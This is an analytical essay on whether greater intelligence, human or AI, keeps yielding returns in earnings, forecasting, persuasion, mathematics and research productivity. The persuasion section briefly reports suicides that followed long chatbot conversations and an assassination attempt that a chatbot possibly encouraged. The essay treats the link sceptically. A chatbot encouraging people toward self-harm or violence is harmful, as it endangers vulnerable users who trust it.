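If ability stopped mattering near the top of the human range, the most able people would achieve no more than those just below them. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Yet they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023). The top 1% is a fairly small group of about 590 men (Wash Park Prophet, *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals*, 2023).

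The study measures how able high earners are, not how much able people earn. If 20% of 100 brilliant people and 2% of 10,000 fairly able people reached the highest pay, the highest earners would be 20 brilliant people and 200 fairly able ones. Their average ability would look modest, even though brilliance made reaching the highest pay ten times as likely.

Early luck can strengthen this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most successful agents were less skilled on average than moderately successful ones, because lucky agents with moderate skill greatly outnumbered highly skilled ones. Keuschnigg and colleagues likewise expected family background and early luck to matter more than ability among top earners.

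Data from neighbouring countries don't show the Swedish plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used similar military tests in Finland, with 336,000 men in the most restricted sample. Average ability rose faster near the top of the pay scale, and 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible test grade. Terviö also compared the earnings of men with different scores, which is closer to measuring what more ability is worth. Their earnings rank rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, then slightly faster.

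*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the same steepening in Finland and Norway, using data on over 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. The countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Even in Sweden, two other analyses of conscripts found a fairly stable link between ability and earnings across the range, according to the review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*.

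Studies of gifted children extend much further into the top of the ability range. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes over 2,300 people who had scored in the top 1% on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by age 13. Because the exam was meant for much older students, their scores varied enough to tell them apart. The researchers divided them into four groups by score and looked at their lives more than 25 years later. The top quarter were markedly more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, published research, a patent or an income in the top 5%. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

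They also report on two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning:

| Achievement | 259 people in Duke University's programme | 320 people in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth | General population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% | Under 2% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% | About 1% |

These results are strong evidence against a plateau within the top 1%, but they don't show whether returns are diminishing. A patent counts as one success whether it is worthless or leads to a new industry, and a doctorate doesn't itself measure useful work. More able children may also differ from less able ones in motivation or in the help they receive. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar standing, but this comparison addresses only part of that problem.

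Pay can be an even worse measure of what someone contributes. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply compared with other sectors without any improvement in the workers' talent, and concludes that they captured a growing share of income unrelated to better skills. Pay can also be too low, as when a scientist whose discovery helps millions of people earns an ordinary salary.

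In some fields, pay tracks achievement better. Chetty, Jaravel and colleagues studied 1.2 million US inventors and found a close link between their incomes and how often others cited their patents. The top 1% of inventors received more than 22% of the group's total income. So even if ability levels off among high earners in general, extra ability may still produce better inventions.

None of these studies includes anyone with abilities far outside the human range. AI may also have a different mix of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Such mistakes could make a brilliant model less useful than a brilliant person. But a person can hold only a few jobs at a time, while a developer can run the same model for millions of customers, so even a small improvement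 could be worth a great deal in total.

### How limited intelligence could still pay

Smith thinks Chollet may be right about the limits of an individual mind, but gives three reasons why AI could still make the economy much more productive. The simplest is that AI agents can be copied, so companies can run more of them by building more data centres, while birth rates limit the number of human minds. Smith expects each person to have far more machines working for them, as happened in the Industrial Revolution, although he doesn't expect output to "explode to infinity".

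The ability to copy AI makes it more valuable, but doesn't necessarily make a more capable model more valuable. If a cheap model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and an expensive one on 10%, ten independent attempts by the cheap model have a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once. At less than a tenth of the price per attempt, the cheap model would be the better buy, if someone could easily recognise a correct answer. But real attempts are rarely independent, as METR's data showed, so extra copies of the cheap model may add much less.

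Smith's next reason is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how to make them, because the method consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Smith suggests that AI could learn such tricks from sensors, smart glasses and gloves, then propose small experiments to improve the process. Lagging companies, such as US rare-earth refiners, might then catch up much faster.

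Smith argues that this would depend on handling large amounts of data quickly, not on raw intelligence. Intelligence in Chollet's sense could still matter, since a model that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them. The idea is largely untested, and a commenter on Noahpinion calls it speculative.

The last possibility is what Smith calls "cloud laws", patterns regular enough to use but too complex for people to state or explain. Language models learned to write fluently even though researchers had spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air or plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in fusion reactors) have similar patterns. If they do, he argues, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools could match AI in science, because people have to simplify ideas to share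 them.

The same reader objects that engineers already control many systems they don't fully understand. A simple controller measures how far a machine has drifted from its target and corrects it, and the reader thinks AI has so far added little to this, even in fusion reactors. Such controllers limit what AI can add where quick corrections are enough, but they can't design a new material or predict the effects of a tax. Smith credits any such discoveries to a computer's memory and capacity for data, not to intelligence. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, because a model that made more of these discoveries would be more capable and could be worth more, even if it learned no more efficiently than a person.

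## Where noise limits what more intelligence can do, and where it does not

A powerful AI might find patterns that people can't, but some outcomes have no pattern to find. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and each toss is independent. Someone who calls heads on a share q of the tosses will be right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is to call heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. No predictor can remove the remaining 40%, which is called irreducible error.

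Forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no. Researchers often mark them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If someone gives a probability p of heads for the biased coin, their average score will be

0.24 + (p − 0.6)²

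| Forecast of heads | Average Brier score | Part that a better forecast would remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

If a coin's true bias is 60%, a forecaster who says 90% can improve a lot by learning it. A forecaster who already says 60% can't improve by being more intelligent, but might by using a camera to measure the speed and spin of each toss. The amount of irreducible error therefore depends on what the forecaster can measure.

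Better measurement has limits too. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose a temperature error doubles every day and a forecast fails once the error reaches one degree. A starting error of a thousandth of a degree allows about ten days of useful forecasts, and an instrument a thousand times more precise adds only about ten more. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", concluded that precise forecasts over very long ranges seem impossible, according to Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*.

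Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion, describes intelligence as a way of filling the gaps between known facts. It does this very well in coding and mathematics, where people can check the answers, but most of what matters comes from complex systems that behave less neatly. Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps better but doesn't produce new facts. That is true of pure reasoning, but a smarter researcher may choose experiments that produce more useful facts.

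### Are people already near the limit?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many fields irreducible error is high and trained people already perform near the limit. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing and that machines far surpass people where speed matters, as in chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. Their limit concerns how predictable the world is, while Chollet's proposed limit concerns how efficiently any mind can learn, so either could exist without the other.

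Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions are imprecise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

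The argument holds only if much of the error is irreducible and people have already removed nearly all the rest. The first doesn't imply the second. For example, no one can predict a fair coin toss, but a forecaster who gives heads a 90% chance will still score much worse on average than one who says 50%.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, uses protein folding to make a similar point. It says people's accuracy at predicting protein shapes levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, so the plateau was far below the limit. This shows that a long period without human progress is poor evidence of irreducible error, though one such case doesn't show that elections are predictable.

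The reply also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest chess computer, but according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the person no longer added anything by about 2013. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore has to limit the human team to the simple tools they mention.

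### Forecasting against the best people

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. In October 2025, they were still clearly ahead of AI on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026.

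They seem to have done so a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

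Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in July 2024, mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasting services, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which made the comparison, also warns that it becomes less reliable with time.

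Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having a team of professional forecasters compete with bots on fresh questions. The bots' scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
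| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Bot quality also mattered a great deal, as the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

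These results agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't clearly passed them. But they would look much the same if AI were about to move ahead. Wilson's figures imply that the summer contest could have confirmed a lead only if it was about six points or more. If scores stay near zero for several more seasons while models keep improving, the case for a limit near human performance will be much stronger.

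Claims that AI has already beaten superforecasters often come from backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts them because information about the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results. Live contests don't have this problem. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models could compete with the best people on political questions, but has since changed his mind. (He also works with an AI forecasting company.)

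### How much error do the best forecasts leave?

One way to look for removable error is to compare forecasters with prediction markets. In these markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for many of its questions. If a forecaster consistently does better than the market, some of the market's error must be removable.

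Very few forecasters beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts from 572 ForecastBench entries. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so Dominus thinks they can fairly be judged without the correction, in which case both beat the market.

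On the 57 questions in this comparison, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. If that difference wasn't luck, at least 17% of the market's error was removable. The other 83% could be mostly noise or mostly ignorance, and the score doesn't show which. We can be sure that more of it was removable only if someone forecasts more accurately than the superforecasters did.

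Many AI systems get much of their forecasting accuracy from market prices. Dominus uses a 0–100 scale on which always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without market prices and 68.1 with them. Copying the prices would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

Average scores also make it hard to see where better judgment would help. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there was little left to predict. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market on questions where the market was least certain. A test with more of those questions might show larger differences between strong and weak forecasters.

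Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting as an example of its superforecasters' advantage over the market. Before the meeting, they gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at times below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. But if the market was at 92%, the 100% forecast beat its Brier score by only 0.0064, and it would have earned the worst possible score if the Fed had held rates. We can't tell from one correct forecast whether the superforecasters had better judgment or too much confidence.

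Tiny improvements in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. If the market gives the biased coin a 58% chance of heads, someone who knows that the true figure is 60% has a Brier score only 0.0004 better, a difference too small to show up on any leaderboard. But each 58-cent contract returns 60 cents on average, a profit of 3.4% before fees, and the trader can repeat the bet. This is one reason nearly flat accuracy doesn't imply flat returns. Much of the trader's gain is someone else's loss, though, so it is a poor measure of the benefit to the whole economy.

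*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim to have used AI to turn $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. That would mean doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander believes the founder, but people who lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences. A bot can also make money by reacting faster or watching more markets than people do, even if its judgment is no better than an expert's.

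### Persuasion and self-interest

Persuasion is also limited by whether a convincing argument exists. A persuader might know exactly how someone will respond to every possible argument and still have none that works. The return to capability in persuasion therefore depends on how many people a better argument could move, as well as on how unpredictable people's responses are.

Success at persuasion also depends on what the persuader asks for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one well-known set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. Neither result shows that a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous or ruinous.

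*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that evidence is already proving the prediction about persuasion wrong. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary human debaters are not at the limit of persuasion. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about self-interest. It also doesn't show how much more persuasive a stronger model would be.

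The reply's other evidence consists of suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly with a chatbot's encouragement. These people acted against their own interests, but we can't tell what they would have done without the chatbot, or whether a person would have had the same influence. The assassination attempt took place in 2021, when chatbots were far weaker than they are now. If the chatbot did influence the man, it was probably because it was always available and agreed with him, rather than because it was highly intelligent.

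To measure the return to capability, researchers would have to give weak and strong models the same instructions and the same amount of time, then compare how often people made a choice that required them to give something up. They would also have to separate the effect of general capability from that of training aimed at persuasion, because a model rewarded for changing people's minds could become more persuasive without becoming better at anything else.

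The number of people reached also matters. If a campaign worker and a model each persuade 3% of the people they talk to, and the worker talks to 1,000 people while the model talks to a million, the worker persuades 30 people and the model 30,000. A model's patience could therefore make an enormous difference even if its success rate per conversation never improved. Limited patience is one of the human weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for.

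### Mathematics without noise

Chance doesn't affect whether a mathematical statement is true or a proof is valid. If a proof exists, failure to find it comes from a lack of ability, time or computing power. This makes mathematics a good place to see what more capability can do when noise doesn't limit the results.

In mid-2025, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score at a competition for high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

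That proof solved one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy help from AI, solved within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science. The problems hadn't become any easier, so the sudden rise in solutions is strong evidence of greater capability.

Much of the wave came in one week in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If all 4,000 attempts cost that much, then counting the failures, each of the 372 results cost about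 $1,100 to $11,000.

Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, so most of the results are not counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. The release also includes apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics, although AI systems ranked the problems.

People can also check mathematics unusually well. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this can be quick. The formal statement of one result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, took nine lines, while the paper took 199 pages. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs in the release and repaired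 14.

Mathematics has limits even without noise. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A more capable model may solve many more of these equations, but no model can have a method that works for all of them.

### What a solved theorem is worth

A famous theorem can be strong evidence of capability and have no immediate economic value. The zeta-function result would have been historic even if the full Riemann hypothesis hadn't followed six weeks later, but Leech and colleagues rate its practicality as "none". The result removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the random versions were already fast.

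Another of OpenAI's results was a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers. The old method took about n × log n steps for numbers with n digits. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new figure as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion digits, that saves about one step in three trillion, before counting any extra work the new method needs. The result overturned a belief about the best possible method, but it will not make computers noticeably faster.

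Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some to become useful once mathematicians understand their new ideas. That may take a while. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the solved problems, found the paper solving it impossible to read without AI help. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone knows what else its methods could do.

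However, djbinder points out that a theorem stays proved, so later work can build on it. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the zeta-function result. The number of solved problems is therefore a poor measure of their eventual value, which could come mostly from a few of them many years from now. Slow institutions may delay that value further.

### Removable error and checkable answers

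A better model improves answers more when more of the remaining error can be removed. If the answers can be checked, users can find the good ones and learn to trust the model faster.

| Task | Error left for a better model to remove | How to check an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling the biased coin | None, once the bias is known | Toss the coin |
| Forecasting an election | Unknown, though the best people and AI systems now do about equally well | Wait for the result |
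| Predicting a protein's shape | A lot before AlphaFold, less since | Measure the shape in a laboratory |
| Proving a theorem | All of it, if a proof exists | Run a proof checker |

Noise limits accuracy and also makes answers harder to check. Suppose one forecaster is right 60% of the time and another 62%. Even with about 2,400 independent questions, luck would move each forecaster's score by about one percentage point either way, so the results might not show which forecaster is better. A proof checker, by contrast, can determine in one run whether a proof is valid. This difference also makes it easier to train a model by trial and error on proofs than on forecasts, because a valid proof is a clear success, while a forecast of 70% may be excellent even if the event never happens.

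When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts by a weaker model can also be an alternative to using a stronger one. This doesn't work for an election forecast, because the buyer has to act before learning which of 50 answers was right. Even a modest improvement in judgment could be valuable in that case, but the buyer may need years of results to tell which model has better judgment.

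## When other inputs hold back the value of better models

Even a correct, easily checked answer is worth little if nobody can act on it. Suppose an AI model suggests drugs to a laboratory that can test ten a year. A model that suggests 1,000 good candidates instead of 100 adds nothing, because the laboratory can still test only ten. The model and the laboratory are complementary inputs, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other.

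A better model could still help this laboratory by choosing better candidates. If one test in ten now finds a useful drug, perfect choices would yield ten times as many drugs. If eight in ten already do, perfect choices would yield only 25% more. Once every test succeeds, the laboratory can find more drugs only by running more tests.

### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. It divides production into two sectors. The intelligence sector contains work that people can do remotely, such as writing or analysing data. The physical sector contains work that needs a body or a machine in a particular place. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. By this definition, roughly 30% of US workers have physical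 jobs.

In their account, physical work changes the world and intelligence makes that work less wasteful. Once there is enough intelligence to remove all the waste, more intelligence adds nothing, which they call intelligence saturation. Kording's blog post *Intelligence saturation* gives the example of a baseball player who would miss some balls even with an infinitely smart brain, because muscles can only move so fast.

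A simple formula shows the effect:

output = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

I is the output of the intelligence sector and P is the output of the physical sector. The formula is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that depends mostly on the smaller number.

| Intelligence (I) | Output when P = 1 | Output when P = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 3.99 |
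| Grows without limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches 4 |

When P is 1, the term 0.5/P stays at 0.5 however large I becomes, so output always stays below 1/0.5, or 2. The first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 0.82 to output, the second 0.16 and the third less than 0.02. If those increases came every month instead of every year, output would approach 2 sooner but still never reach it. More physical capacity raises that limit. At I = 100, doubling P lifts output from 1.98 to 3.92, while doubling I lifts it only to 1.99.

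Near the ceiling, the economy can grow only about as fast as its physical side. Kording and Marinescu report that capital in use in the US grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, while the population now grows by less than 1% a year. Even if the whole physical sector grew by 3.4% a year, the ceiling would take about 21 years to double. They also report that the cost of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, a fivefold drop that would take about 14 months at AI's pace. The robot prices come from a 2021 source, so those for the last few years must be forecasts.

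### How easily intelligence can replace physical work

The ceiling exists only if intelligence is a poor substitute for physical work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Below 1, the inputs are complements and there is a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes and there is none. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use a more general formula:

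Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, τ is the weight on the physical sector, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, so output can't exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P. The table uses their value of τ = 0.2 and keeps P at 1, so output starts at 1 in every row.

| Elasticity | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
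| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 (their main case) | 4.4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 32 | About 2 million |
| 1.33 | 6.9 | 56 | None |

In their main case, output could therefore grow about elevenfold before levelling off. They also test an elasticity of 0.9, which puts the ceiling so high that it hardly matters. The last two rows look similar after a tenfold increase in intelligence, although only one has a ceiling, so we can't tell from steady gains so far whether returns will eventually flatten.

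Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu borrow the figure of 0.6 from research on how US manufacturers substitute machines for workers, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The comparison is loose because much factory labour is physical. They chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate a particular wage pattern, not because data supported it. Intelligence also has no agreed unit. They measure the quantity of AI as computing power adjusted for better software, but no one knows whether ten more points on the ECI would double I or multiply it by ten.

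Three findings cited as evidence of saturation also fit other explanations. Ability plateaus among top Swedish earners, but Finnish and Norwegian data don't show this plateau. Research productivity falls by 8–10% a year as the number of researchers grows, but that could happen because scientists make the easiest discoveries first. In surveys from late 2024, US workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. Most of the difference between those two figures comes from people who didn't use AI, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

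The elasticity also affects wages. When Kording and Marinescu simulate automating intelligence tasks with a fixed amount of AI, wages rise at first because cheap intelligence makes physical workers more productive, then fall as displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs. Doubling physical capital makes the early rise larger. If AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off. With an elasticity of 1.33 and AI that doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete but can later grow without limit. So the conditions that allow the most economic growth are also the most likely to hurt workers during the transition.

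### Could robots raise the ceiling?

A reader of Kording's post objects that a lack of intelligence may limit robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would let existing robots do many more jobs, and P would rise along with I. The fall in robot prices doesn't settle this, because a $20,000 robot can do more with better software.

In Noahpinion, Smith adds that companies can build more robots as well as more data centres. Cheap batteries make robots more practical. The intelligence doesn't have to fit inside the machine, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

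Even a weak link between intelligence and physical capacity removes the ceiling on output. Suppose that each tenfold increase in I also raises P by 26%. In the harmonic-mean example, output then rises from 1 to 2.24, 3.12 and 3.98 as I rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. After that, each tenfold increase in I raises output by only about 26%, so returns still diminish steeply.

Kording and Marinescu allow for something like this when they say technology could gradually turn physical tasks into intelligence tasks, which would raise the elasticity. Robots still need metal, energy and factories, so how quickly P can rise is uncertain. But a forecast that holds P fixed for decades while AI improves a thousandfold leaves out one of the main things people would use AI for, which is raising P.

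### Marginal returns to intelligence in research

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed complementary inputs in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from a little more of one input. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by considering how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

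Amodei lists five things that could limit the value of more intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, so some error is irreducible. Laws and habits slow the use of new technology, and physical laws set fixed limits.

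He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time. Researchers might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or build a larger particle accelerator sooner. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few scientists often make several of them, and that some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

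The delay over CRISPR does suggest that a good idea was missing. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, because a scientist who has made one great discovery usually gets more money and better colleagues for the next. Looking only at successes also leaves out clever ideas that failed in the laboratory.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models Amodei's question mathematically, treating research as a large set of tasks and the rate of progress as an average of how much researchers and machines get done on each. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated which type of average fits each of hundreds of fields, and the median estimate was close to the harmonic mean. That study compared people, not machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

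About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones takes this as the share spent on machine tasks and asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If task outputs combine as a harmonic mean, research speeds up for two reasons. The third of the budget that paid for machine tasks can now go to human tasks, which increases the amount of work done on them by half. Machine tasks also stop limiting overall progress, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.5. Together these make research 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5). If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes and telescopes, research becomes 1.44 times as fast (1.2 × 1.2).

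Taking over tasks from researchers makes a much bigger difference. The table applies Jones's formula to infinitely capable machines, so the figures are upper limits.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that machines take over | Largest possible increase in the rate of progress |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Amodei's tenfold increase would therefore require machines to take over slightly more than half of what researchers now do. The table also shows that bottlenecks don't always produce diminishing returns. Improving a model only at tasks it already does will soon add little, but each new group of tasks it takes over adds more than the last, because fewer human tasks remain to slow the work down.

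Jones expects very large gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He notes that in his own field, economics, a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't advanced nearly as fast as computing speed.

Amodei answers that AI would do far more than analyse data. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, which in Jones's terms means taking over many more tasks. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and Jones's equations include the cost of research but not the time spent waiting. But choosing experiments better could reduce the waiting. If a project needs eight rounds of experiments that last six months each, analysing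 the results instantly saves almost none of the four years. An AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only four rounds would save two years, even though each round still took six months.

Even the small gains in these calculations could matter a great deal. Increasing US productivity growth by 44% would raise it from 1.8% to about 2.6% a year. After 150 years at that rate, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times.

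### When people hold back the model

Sometimes the person using a better model limits how much it helps. The clearest evidence comes from Merali's trial, which randomly assigned over 500 professionals to one of 13 AI models or to none. Most of them came from an online research platform, and a screening survey had rejected about 90% of applicants. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, testing a hypothesis and making a project schedule. Each task paid $15, or $30 if an expert rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

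Having any AI model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. AI helped much more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required other software, such as a spreadsheet or email. It added $1.58 a minute to participants' total earnings on analysis and writing tasks and $0.34 a minute on tasks that required other software, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Merali estimates that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, with the same difference between types of task. The annual reduction was 10.7% for analysis and writing and 4.8% for tasks that used other software, though this difference could again be due to chance. He attributes 56% of the overall improvement to greater computing power and 44% to better algorithms, but the estimate for computing power is too imprecise for that split to be reliable.

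Some of the 8% may not come from better models. Merali's trend includes the control group, which had no AI, and dates it to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model saved the same amount of time, the trend would still slope downward, because the people at its starting point had no AI. On the analytical tasks, grades improve by about 0.38 points a year under the same method, but among people who had a model, grades didn't improve with the model's computing power.

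The size of the basic time saving is also uncertain. AI raised average earnings per minute by 81.3% but cut the average time by only 101 to 143 seconds, from nearly 27 minutes, and that cut could be due to chance. Both results can be true because a few very fast workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. If two people each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, they both earn $0.75 a minute. If one takes five minutes and the other 35, their total time is the same but their average earnings are $1.71 a minute. Merali's forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade is based on the 81.3% figure. Using the larger estimate of the time saved instead would reduce the forecast to less than 8%.

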